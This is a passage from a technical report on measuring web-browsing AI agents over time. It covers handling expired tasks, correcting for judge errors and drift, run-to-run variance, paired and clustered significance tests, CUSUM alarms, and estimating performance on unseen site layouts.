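| Count expired tasks as failures | 70.0 | 63.0 | 78.0 |
| Replace them | 70.0 | 67.0 | 83.0 |
| Remove them from all scores | 70.2 | 67.0 | 83.0 |

Online-Mind2Web replaces tasks with new ones of matching difficulty, which Xue and colleagues measure by the number of steps a person needs. Tasks that take up to five steps are easy, those that take six to ten are medium, and longer ones are hard. Replacement keeps the benchmark at 300 tasks, but two tasks with the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty. In the example, the old agent would score 69% in November if it passed all six replacements and 63% if it failed them all. The choice of replacements could therefore hide nearly all of the decline or none of it. Reporting results on the retained tasks separately avoids this problem.

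Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, combine manual checks with archived versions. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic online and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide show. They try to keep tasks from expiring by asking for information that rarely changes and appears on several sites. They also promise to periodically check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, because grading relies on data from those pages. They will switch to automatic checks only once those are as accurate as the manual ones.

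Every change to KNOWS creates a new version, and the old one stays in an archive. A reader can then see exactly which tasks an old score refers to, but nobody can rerun an archived task if its site has changed. To compare scores from two versions, a tester needs either tasks that appear in both or an agent that ran on both while both still worked.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long research tasks, doesn't store most of the answers. Its judge breaks each answer into separate claims and checks them against the pages the agent cited, so nobody has to edit the task when a shop changes a price. This method doesn't help if the site removes its product search, so the developers also plan to update or replace such tasks. The method can also miss a change in difficulty. If the cheapest suitable hotel moves from the first page of results to the fifth, the task is still valid but takes more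 steps.

*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends removing an expired task from the benchmark and recalculating every earlier score without it. Old and new scores are then comparable because they cover the same tasks. In the example, the recalculated scores still show a fall of 3.2 points, all of it due to interface changes. This method works only if testers have published or kept the result for each task.

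Recalculating scores without expired tasks can change old rankings. Suppose agent A passed 80 of 100 tasks and agent B passed 78. Ten tasks then expire, and A had passed nine of them and B five. A's score becomes 71 out of 90 (78.9%), and B's becomes 73 out of 90 (81.1%).

Removing expired tasks also shrinks the benchmark. At the 12.3% yearly expiry rate that Pan and colleagues found, 300 tasks would become about 202 after three years. The remaining tasks would probably come from sites that rarely change, which would make later decay look slower than it is on the web as a whole.

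A continuous evaluation should probably remove expired tasks from the main series, publish the share removed, and score any replacements as a separate group. Publishing the share matters because when a site removes a feature, its users lose it even if the benchmark no longer includes it.

### Checking the judge in every round

Adding a stricter reviewer can hide a real improvement. In the interview study, one reviewer scored recordings alone until 21 May 2026, when a stricter colleague joined. The colleague's average scores for the same batches were 0.79 standard deviations lower, and the raw trend flattened. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August.

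The researchers could adjust for the difference in strictness between the two reviewers because the first reviewer continued to score every batch. They can measure the difference by comparing both reviewers' scores for the same batch, then remove it from the trend. This works if each reviewer's strictness stays constant and neither reviewer systematically gets the harder cases. The same method can link an old judge model to its replacement if both score the same runs before the old one becomes unavailable.

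Reported agreement rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Comparison | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, *Emergence WebVoyager* | Whole runs | 95.9% |
| Judge using o4-mini and people, Xue and colleagues | Whole runs | 85.7% |
| Grading programs and an expert, Gill and colleagues | Single requirements | 82% |
| GPT-4o and people, in a study cited by Yuan and colleagues | Agent runs | 68% |
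| Judge and corrected human verdicts, *Mind2Web 2* | Single claims | 99.0% |

Two judges can often agree by chance if most requirements pass. Corrected for chance, agreement in the study by Gill and colleagues was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 99% for *Mind2Web 2* is also less impressive over a whole task. The average task needs 34 basic checks, so if errors were independent, the judge would have a 71% chance of getting them all right (0.99³⁴), though not every wrong check would change the final verdict. Human evaluators make mistakes too, so their verdicts need a second reviewer when used to test a judge. The *Mind2Web 2* judge and a human evaluator disagreed on 35 of 720 checks, and a second look showed that the human was wrong in 27.

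If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct the score. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the observed score combines correctly passed successes with wrongly passed failures:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

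Solving for the true score gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed score is 0.80, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.80, the corrected score is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a sample of human-labelled runs and publishing a confidence interval with the corrected score. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled cases per group were too few for a precise correction. In our example, about 41 of 48 runs would be successes, so the estimated sensitivity would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. A sensitivity of 0.95 would give a corrected score of 0.80, while 0.85 would give 0.92.

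The correction becomes especially unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that reusing the same error rates for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. The results from Xue and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong. Their published success and agreement rates are enough to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of the o4-mini judge for each agent:

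| Agent | Score from people | Score from judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Correcting one agent's score with another agent's error rates can make the score less accurate. If a tester used Claude's error rates to correct Operator's score, the result would be 73%, which is 12 points too high. The uncorrected score was only three points too low.

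The same thing can happen over time. Suppose the agent's true score stays at 86%, but the judge becomes stricter and its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The observed score drops from 80% to 71%. If the tester still uses the old error rates, the corrected score drops to 73%, so the correction increases the false decline from nine points to 12.

To catch this, the tester can keep a fixed set of old runs with agreed human verdicts and have the judge rescore them every round. Any change in those scores beyond ordinary variation must come from the judge. People should also label some new runs from each agent, because even an unchanged judge can make different errors on new behaviour.

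### A replica as a control

Running the same agents on a replica helps show whether an agent has changed, because an unchanged agent should keep roughly the same score there.

| Live score | Replica score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The sites, the tasks, access or the live judge changed |
| Falls | Falls | The agent's model, software or memory changed |
| Steady | Falls | The agent got worse, but easier sites or a more lenient judge hid it |

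This check is most useful for hosted models, whose providers can change them without notice. For an open-weight reference agent, it shows whether the tester has missed a change in the setup, such as an automatic browser update.

The replica's grading needs to be stable too. On Yuan and colleagues' sites, the agent arrives at a short answer or code, which a model only has to compare with the correct one. The sites also run from ordinary files without a server, so they are easy to maintain.

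Even a replica with its own pop-ups can't show the effect of new bot blocks, redesigns or pop-ups on real sites. A steady replica score also doesn't prove that the agent is unchanged, because a model update could affect a skill that the replica doesn't test, such as using a pop-up calendar.

### Limiting the cost and the harm to sites

Long tasks are expensive to check by hand. Gill and colleagues estimate that a person needs about three hours for each KNOWS task, so one pass through all 110 would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. Checking only the pages used for grading is much cheaper. Agents can also skip tasks that have failed the replay check.

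Automatic judging can also require many model requests. The judge that Xue and colleagues built examines every screenshot separately, and Operator's runs often produced more than 100. They trained a small model to pick out the important screenshots, which cut the large model's work to two requests per run. Average agreement with people was 87.0%. Those two requests went to a hosted model, so the tester still has to watch for changes in the judge.

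A tester can also save money by running fewer rounds. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for the best interval between evaluations when drift matters more than sampling error:

best interval = √(2 × cost of a round / (cost of uncertainty × drift rate))

The interval between evaluation rounds should double if each round costs four times as much, and halve if reliability drifts four times as fast. In one set of interview data, an evaluation lost much of its value after about five weeks, but that estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes. Web agents may need a different interval.

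The tasks should avoid affecting other people. Pan and colleagues exclude logins, personal information and actions that can't be undone. Gill and colleagues avoid purchases and messages, and recommend creating a separate account for tests. *Emergence WebVoyager* replaces an instruction to "book" a hotel with one to "find" a hotel. Our hotel task goes as far as the payment page, where some booking systems may hold a room, so stopping at the page that describes the room would be safer.

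An evaluation can also send a site a lot of traffic. Two agents that each attempt 35 tasks on one site three times, loading 20 pages per attempt, make 4,200 page requests. Spread over a week, that is 25 an hour, which would be a very small load for a large travel site. A small hotel's site might need a lower limit.

When a site shows a CAPTCHA, the tester should record it and let a person decide whether to continue. *Emergence WebVoyager* calls it unethical to expect agents to bypass these checks. Disguising the agent to get past a block would also hide a change in access that the evaluation should detect.

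## How many runs does it take to detect a decline?

An evaluation with 300 tasks will miss a five-point drop about half the time if it runs each task once per round, but rarely if it runs each task five times. These estimates assume a fairly inconsistent agent, whose result changes from one run to the next on about one task in six even when the agent and the sites stay the same. A more consistent agent needs fewer runs.

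### The same agent on the same task

In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model's score on one expense claim fell from 0.80 in the first run to 0.10 in the third, while a Gemini model's rose from 0.10 to 0.70. A tester who saw only the first runs would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from one who saw only the third.

Some of this variation comes from the model, which normally picks its words partly at random. Testers can turn that off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but the hardware can still produce different outputs from the same input (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*). Slow pages and timeouts add more variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested UI-TARS-1.5 with the randomness removed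 from both the model and its hardware calculations. Even so, it solved an average of 29.0% of desktop tasks per run but only 20.5% in all three runs.

The table also includes results from *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues), which tested privacy and security settings on live sites, and *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents.

| Source | Agent and tasks | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
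|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Agent S3 with GPT-5, desktop tasks | 10 | 78% | 36% |
| Hajimiri and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, replica shop | 3 | 54% | 42% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, live sites | 3 | 90% | 51% |
| *cua-speedrun* | Astra at low effort, 50 tasks | 5 | 88% | 84% |

The gap widens with more runs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Ramesh and colleagues also repeated every task that had failed in the first trial but only a sample of those that had succeeded, which probably exaggerates the agent's inconsistency. Some of the variation may also come from changes to the live sites, since Steam renamed a menu item during their experiments. The Astra result suggests that a recent model can be very consistent, at least on some tasks.

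An agent's total score usually varies much less than its results on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual interface components, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs, although its results changed on 17.3% of the 278 tasks. About 24 tasks went from success to failure, and about 24 went the other way. On the live sites of *PersonaTrail*, the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points. But *AgentSWE* (2026) reports 10.4 points for an unchanged agent run four times on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Testers therefore need to measure the variation in their own setup.

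Many published scores come from a single run, including all 22 on Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard. Only five of the 300 tasks separate second place from sixth there, so another run could easily reorder those agents.

### The smallest drop that two separate rounds can show

Suppose an agent scores about 80% in two rounds, each with its own random set of 300 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is:

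standard error of one score = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 2.3 points

standard error of the difference = √2 × 2.3 = 3.3 points

To be significant at the 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 6.4 points. A difference that large would arise one time in 20 if the agent's true success rate hadn't changed.

A true drop of 6.4 points would go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed drop as to enlarge it. The true drop has to be about ten points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a five-point drop with the same reliability would take about 1,100 tasks per round.

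### Rerunning the same tasks

Reusing the same tasks removes the chance that one round simply drew harder ones. Suppose that 30 of the 300 tasks turn from success to failure and 15 turn from failure to success, for a net drop of five points. The other 255 results stay the same and say nothing about whether the agent got better or worse. If nothing had changed, the 45 others would split between losses and gains like 45 coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

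(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (30 − 15)² / 45 = 225 / 45 = 5.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the drop is significant. A five-point drop would not have been significant with separate sets of tasks. A more cautious version of the test, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, gives a p-value of 0.037. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 0.7 to 9.3 points.

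El Hattami and colleagues used the cautious version of the paired test to compare SKILL.nb with ReasoningBank on the same 812 tasks. SKILL.nb scored 53.7% and ReasoningBank 49.8%, and their separate confidence intervals overlapped. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.029. If each system had run a different set of 812 tasks, the same scores would have given a p-value of about 0.12.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rerun of the same 100 tasks with the same prompts, in which the agent failed six tasks it had previously completed and completed nine it had previously failed. McNemar's statistic is 9 / 15 = 0.6, with a p-value of 0.44. The 15 changed results alone might have looked like evidence of site drift.

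The test can also detect the effect of small interface changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the share of desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs. When two of the runs had cosmetic changes to the screen, the share fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a significant net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5's net loss of ten tasks was not significant.

### How many times to run each task

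If the tester runs every task several times in each round and averages the results, the agent's inconsistency matters less. For an unchanged agent, the smallest significant difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(share of results that change between runs / (tasks × runs per task))

With 300 tasks and the 17.3% found for GPT-5 mini, this gives:

| Runs of each task per round | Smallest significant drop |
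|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points |
| 3 | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |

A true drop has to be about one and a half times as large as these figures to be detected four times out of five. Because of the square root, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents that fits this pattern, in which detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. The underlying data appear to come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analysed 60,000 runs and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a tester saw.

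Consistent agents need far fewer runs. In the Astra tests, two runs would differ on only 1.6% of tasks on average. The formula is unreliable with so few changes, but an exact calculation is easy. If an agent loses six of 300 tasks and gains none, its score drops two points. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of all six changes going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03, so the drop would be significant after a single run per round.

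More runs can't make up for a narrow set of tasks, however. They measure more precisely how the agent does on these 300 tasks, but provide little information about how it would do on others. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, therefore treats each task as one unit when calculating confidence intervals, no matter how many times the agent repeats it.

### When one redesign breaks many tasks

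McNemar's test assumes that each task changes independently. On a live benchmark, a single new calendar could break every hotel search on a site. Suppose the 300 tasks are spread evenly over 15 sites, and one site accounts for the whole net loss of 15 tasks, while losses and gains cancel out on each of the other 14. The tester can then calculate the net loss for each site and treat these 15 numbers as the data:

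average loss = 1 task per site

standard error = 3.9 / √15 = 1.0

t = 1.0 / 1.0 = 1.0

The p-value is now about 0.33. The agent has probably got worse on the site that changed, and a few more runs there could confirm it. But a decline on one site out of 15 is weak evidence that the agent is declining across the web.

The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance of a score. If each site has m tasks and the results of two tasks on the same site have a correlation of ρ:

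design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. *Emergence WebVoyager* has 535 tasks on 15 sites, or about 36 per site, and Operator scored 68.6%. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be 2.0 points. If the correlation between tasks on the same site (ρ) is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect is 4.5 and the standard error is 4.2 points. The 535 tasks then give the same precision as about 120 independent ones.

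This table shows the effect of adding tasks or sites, with the same score and ρ. The last row has the layout of Online-Mind2Web.

| Benchmark | Design effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 535 tasks on 15 sites | 4.5 | 4.2 points |
| 1,070 tasks on the same 15 sites | 8.0 | 4.0 points |
| 535 tasks on 30 sites | 2.7 | 3.3 points |
| 300 tasks on 136 sites | 1.1 | 2.8 points |

Doubling the tasks on the same sites hardly reduces the standard error, which would still be 3.8 points with unlimited tasks. If the score is meant to represent the web as a whole, adding sites is better than adding tasks once (m − 1)ρ is above about 1, which at this ρ means more than 11 tasks per site. Extra tasks or runs are more useful for measuring a particular site. With 35 tasks on one site and an agent as inconsistent as GPT-5 mini, the smallest significant drop is about 14 points with one run per round and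 six points with five runs.

The right value of ρ depends on what the tester wants to measure. Operator did much worse on Booking.com than on Apple's site, which raises the correlation between scores on the same site. But if Booking.com is equally hard in both rounds, that difference cancels out when the tester compares the rounds. To measure a decline, the tester needs the correlation between changes in results on the same site, which could be low for months and then jump after a redesign.

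*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that calculates the clustered standard error from the results, so the tester doesn't have to guess ρ. The tester can instead use the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sites at random and recalculates the score. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) applies it to 120 web tests in 29 groups. With few groups, the bootstrap intervals are slightly too narrow. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, 95% intervals based on 15 groups contained the true value only 92% of the time. Intervals based on the t-distribution, as in the 15-site example, contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

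### Testing every month without constant false alarms

A tester who checks for a decline every month has many chances to be wrong. If twelve independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Comparing every month with the same January score makes the tests depend on each other, which lowers this figure somewhat. But if the January score was high by luck, false alarms will tend to repeat month after month.

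More frequent checks make false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested alarms on streams of graded AI answers in which nothing had drifted. A standard test, repeated after every new result, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, reduces false alarms by adding up evidence over several rounds. It works like this:

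1. Run the reference agent several times at the start to find its average score and the standard deviation between rounds. Suppose these are 80% and 2 points.
2. After each later round, calculate how many standard deviations the score is below 80%.
3. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that small dips don't build up.
4. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
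5. Raise an alarm when the total goes above 3.

| Month | Score | Standard deviations below 80% | After allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 79% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| March | 81% | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| April | 77% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| May | 78% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| June | 77% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| July | 77% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The alarm goes off in July, although no single score was low enough to be significant. The total was last at zero in March, so the decline probably began between the March and April rounds. The tester can start looking for the cause in that interval, using the audit and replay checks described earlier.

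The allowance and the alarm level determine the chart's average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the average number of samples before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real shift. With the settings above, a standard approximation gives about 118 rounds between false alarms, or nearly ten years of monthly tests. A lasting drop of two points takes about six rounds to detect, and a drop of four points takes between two and three.

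The chart depends heavily on the starting average. If the agent's true score was 79% rather than 80%, the chart would give a false alarm about every 17 rounds. Running the test several times in January is therefore worthwhile, because it gives a more accurate average. When tasks expire, the tester has to recalculate the starting average without them.

Always-valid tests offer a stricter guarantee. They can work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with $1 and bets each round at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that, if the claim is true, the chance of the total ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the tester raises an alarm at $20 and can check as often as necessary. In *Who Drifted*'s comparison, a test of this kind kept false alarms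 within the chosen limit and detected every drift that it had enough test examples to detect. A method related to the CUSUM chart also controlled false alarms but missed a subtle drift.

### How often to run a round

Frequent rounds cost money, but rare ones leave a broken agent in use for longer. Suppose that harmful site changes occur at a rate of λ per month, each round costs K, and every month of undetected failure costs L. If the next round always detects the problem, the average delay is half the interval T, so:

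monthly cost = K / T + λ × L × T / 2

best interval = √(2K / (λL))

This has the same square-root form as the formula by Zhang and Esposito, with the harm from a late alarm in place of the cost of uncertainty. For the booking form discussed earlier, λ is 0.039 a month if one change in ten is harmful. With a cost of $200 per round and $2,000 per month of undetected failure:

best interval = √(2 × 200 / (0.039 × 2,000)) = 2.3 months

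If undetected failure costs ten times as much, the best interval falls to about three weeks. If one $200 round covers 15 sites, each with the original costs and rate of change, the best interval falls to about 18 days.

One pass through the 300 tasks on the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard costs between about $5 and $1,610, depending on the agent, although Princeton warns that some of these figures are twice the true cost. Five runs per task with the most expensive agent could cost about $8,000.

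A smaller drop can take several rounds to detect. If detection takes d rounds on average, the delay becomes (d − ½)T, and the formula changes to:

best interval = √(K / (λL(d − ½)))

With the CUSUM settings above, a four-point drop takes about 2.6 rounds to detect, which shortens the best interval for the booking form from 2.3 months to 1.1. The tester could instead run each task more times per round, which lowers d but raises K.

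Both formulas assume that harmful changes come at a steady rate. If a travel site always redesigns its pages before the summer season, the tester should schedule extra rounds then. A quick daily check of the date boxes and filters can also trigger a round when they change.

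## How can failure on an unseen layout be estimated?

To estimate how an agent will perform on an untested layout, a tester needs to know its average score and how much its scores vary between sites. With results from 15 sites, the average can be accurate to about ten percentage points, but the score on the next site could still be anywhere from 29% to 100%. A few runs on the new layout quickly narrow that range, and some methods can use runs that nobody has checked.

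### New tasks, new designs and new sites

"Unseen" can mean three things, and each one needs a different test.

| What is new | What the tester sets aside |
|---|---|
| A task on a site the agent has already worked on | Some tasks from every site |
| The design of a known site | The newest version of each site |
| The whole site | Every task on some of the sites |

Many evaluations set aside random tasks for testing, but this doesn't test the agent on new sites because every site also appears in the data used to build the agent.

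Even a new task on a familiar site can be hard. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, trained two small models on solutions to 115 WebArena tasks and tested them on 174 others from the same replica sites. Of the test tasks, 47 differed from a training task only in details, such as which product to add to a wish list. The larger model completed 33% of these tasks but 6% of the other 127. The 47 tasks may also have been easier, which would explain some of the gap.

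Mind2Web's cross-task test set has new tasks on sites from the training data, its cross-website set has new sites, and its cross-domain set has sites from fields that the training data doesn't cover. The table shows the percentage of single steps that agents got right. The first four rows come from El Hattami and colleagues and the last two from Gan and colleagues. The two groups presented pages to the agents differently, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

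| Method | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 40.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| AWM | 43.6 | 31.6 | 35.5 |
| ReasoningBank | 44.9 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
| SKILL.nb | 45.0 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained on web steps | 46.2 | 40.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on web steps | 50.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 |

Every method did 5 to 12 points worse on the cross-website set than on the cross-task set, probably because the sites in the cross-website set are harder rather than because they are unfamiliar. Sites from new fields should be the least familiar, yet no method did worse on them than on the cross-website set. CodeAct, the only one of the first four methods without a memory of earlier tasks, still did 8.6 points worse on the cross-website set. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester would have to run the same tasks on the same site with two versions of an agent,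 one built with data from that site and one without.

Step scores also hide large differences in task completion. SKILL.nb's step score was 12% lower on the cross-domain set than on the cross-task set (39.7 against 45.0), but its task completion rate was 60% lower (1.9% against 4.7%). Completion rates are low on both sets because an agent must match every recorded step on Mind2Web's saved pages.

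Test set names can also mislead. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a study of agents that learn from experience, warns that its main experiment built the agents' memory from the same tasks it later used for testing. An agent can therefore have a "cross-website" score on sites it has already visited.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Leave-one-site-out testing uses every site as a new site in turn:

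1. Set aside all the tasks on one site.
2. Use only the other sites to train the agent, fill its memory, write its instructions and choose any thresholds.
3. Predict the agent's score on the missing site, with a range.
4. Run the agent there and compare the result with the prediction.
5. Repeat this for every site.

If the agent is a fixed general-purpose model with an empty memory, leaving out a site can't change the agent's score on that site. Leaving sites out is still useful because it shows how good the predictions are.

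In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Operator averaged 68.6% over 15 sites. It scored 35% on Booking.com and averaged about 71% on the other 14, so a tester who used the 14-site average to forecast its Booking.com score would have been wrong by 36 points.

Sites that share an owner or a page template should be left out together, because the agent may otherwise have already seen the "new" layout on another site. The same method works for larger groups. *TokenCast* (2026) left out each of ten kinds of application in turn to test predictions of how much text an agent would process. Adding 10 tasks from the missing kind reduced the errors, and adding 20 reduced them further. A few trial runs should also help predict success, though the study didn't test this.

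### The average and the next site

A simple model describes how an agent's success varies between sites:

logit(p_s) = μ + u_s

Here p_s is the agent's success rate on site s, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. μ is the log-odds of success on a typical site, and u_s is how much easier or harder site s is than that. The model treats each u_s as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Using the logit keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%.

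If μ = 1 and σ = 1, the agent succeeds 73% of the time on a typical site, 50% on a site one standard deviation harder, and 88% on a site one standard deviation easier.

The difference between estimating the average and predicting the next site is easiest to see in ordinary percentages. Suppose that 15 sites have a mean of 68.6%, as for Operator, and a standard deviation of 18 points, a figure chosen for illustration. The 95% ranges are:

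average over all such sites = 68.6 ± 2.14 × 18 / √15 = 68.6 ± 10 points

score on the next site = 68.6 ± 2.14 × 18 × √(1 + 1/15) = 68.6 ± 40 points

The average therefore lies between about 59% and 79%, but the next site's score could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. The upper limit is capped at 100% because the calculation gives an impossible 109%. On the logit scale, μ = 0.93 and σ = 0.95 give about the same mean and spread, and the range for the next site becomes 24% to 95%.

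Testing more sites hardly narrows the second range, because that range reflects real differences between sites. With 136 sites and the same spread, the average would be accurate to about three points, but the next site's score could still be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

A few tasks on the new site are much more informative. Part of the 18-point spread is chance, since 35 tasks per site give a standard error of about 7.8 points. The sites' true rates therefore have a standard deviation of about √(18² − 7.8²) = 16.2 points. A standard formula shows how many tasks on the new site the results from the old sites are worth:

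equivalent tasks = 0.686 × 0.314 / 0.162² − 1 = 7.2

So everything the tester has learned from the 15 old sites is worth about seven tasks on the new one. If the agent then passes 3 of 10 tasks there, the combined estimate is:

(7.2 × 0.686 + 3) / (7.2 + 10) = 46%

For a redesign of a known site, the tester already has the agent's score on the current design and only needs to know how much scores vary between designs. The experiment by Ishmam and Marino gives a rough idea. Across their five historical designs, the logit of Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 when it read the accessibility tree and 0.93 when it used marked screenshots. The difference between two designs varies √2 times as much. If an agent now scores 80% and its logit varies in the same way, its score after a redesign would have these 95% ranges:

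| Input | Score after a redesign |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 71% to 87% |
| Marked screenshot | 23% to 98% |

For the agent that uses screenshots, a redesign on this scale creates about as much uncertainty as a new site. These ranges are rough because they come from one small model and five designs. The designs span more than 20 years, so an ordinary redesign should change less. But the scores are averages over three sites, and results on a single site would vary more.

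### When no site has failed

Suppose an agent manages to book a room on all 30 hotel sites that a tester has picked at random. Some hotel sites could still defeat it. If a share q of all hotel sites did, the chance of missing every one of them in 30 picks would be (1 − q)³⁰. The largest share that is still reasonably likely is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

With no failures among 30 sites, the failing share could still be almost 10%. This limit can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of sites, which gives 3/30 = 10%. One failure among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

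The upper limit on the share of sites where an agent fails depends on how many sites are tested. If the agent succeeds at ten tasks on each of 30 hotel sites, the 300 successes don't establish that the failing share is below 3/300 = 1%. If a tenth of hotel sites have a calendar that the agent can't use, the chance that none of them is among the 30 is 0.9³⁰ = 4%, however many tasks the tester runs on each site. Extra tasks make it more certain that the agent works on those 30 sites, but they don't test it on new calendars. To get the limit down to 1%, the tester needs about 300 sites.

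The extra tasks do help in estimating the share of tasks the agent fails across all sites. The limit then falls between 1% and 10%, depending on how similar the results are within a site, which also determines the design effect.

### Estimates from runs that nobody has judged

Once a new layout is online, an agent can attempt hundreds of tasks on it in a day. Judging whether each run succeeded takes longer, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without judging any runs.

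One of these methods uses the model's own confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call it Average Thresholded Confidence. For a web agent, it would work like this:

1. Take 100 runs on old layouts that people have judged, of which, say, 80 succeeded.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 80 of the runs exceed, whether or not they are the same 80. Suppose it is 0.62.
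3. Count how many runs on the new layout exceed 0.62. If 65 of 100 do, the predicted success rate is 65%.

The method assumes that confidence and success are related in the same way on both layouts. If the agent is just as confident on the new layout but wrong more often, the method will miss the decline. Garg and colleagues found that the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on a range of classification tasks. They also proved that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

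Failure is also harder to estimate for web agents because a run has many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why well-calibrated confidence at each step doesn't give well-calibrated confidence for the whole run. The agent may recover from a wrong click, but one wrong date can ruin a booking even if every other step was right. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tries using the last step's confidence, the average across steps, and the lowest of any step as the confidence for the whole run, in tests that include a simulated shop.

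The confidence measure also has to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small models on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. They measured how often a successful run had a higher confidence score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Results for scores based on the probabilities of the model's words ranged from only 0.45 to 0.70. The best scores based on the model's internal states ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, but testers usually can't see those states in a hosted model.

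Some evidence suggests that confidence falls on unfamiliar websites. Gan and colleagues added small modules to their models that choose an action directly and report a confidence. With a strict threshold, the modules were confident enough to act on 12% of steps in the cross-website set, the lowest share of any test set. For the method to work, though, confidence has to fall by the right amount. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method predicts web agents' success rates on new sites.

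Another approach uses agreement between models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* is based on the observation that, for many kinds of data, the relationship between accuracy on old and new data is the same as the relationship between models' agreement on old and new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this to predict accuracy without labels for the new data. Suppose that two models agree on 80% of the old examples and 70% of the new ones, and another two agree on 90% and 85%. These points lie on the line:

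new = 1.5 × old − 50

A model that was right on 85% of the old examples should then be right on about 77.5% of the new ones. In practice, the method uses more pairs of models and rescales the percentages before fitting the line.

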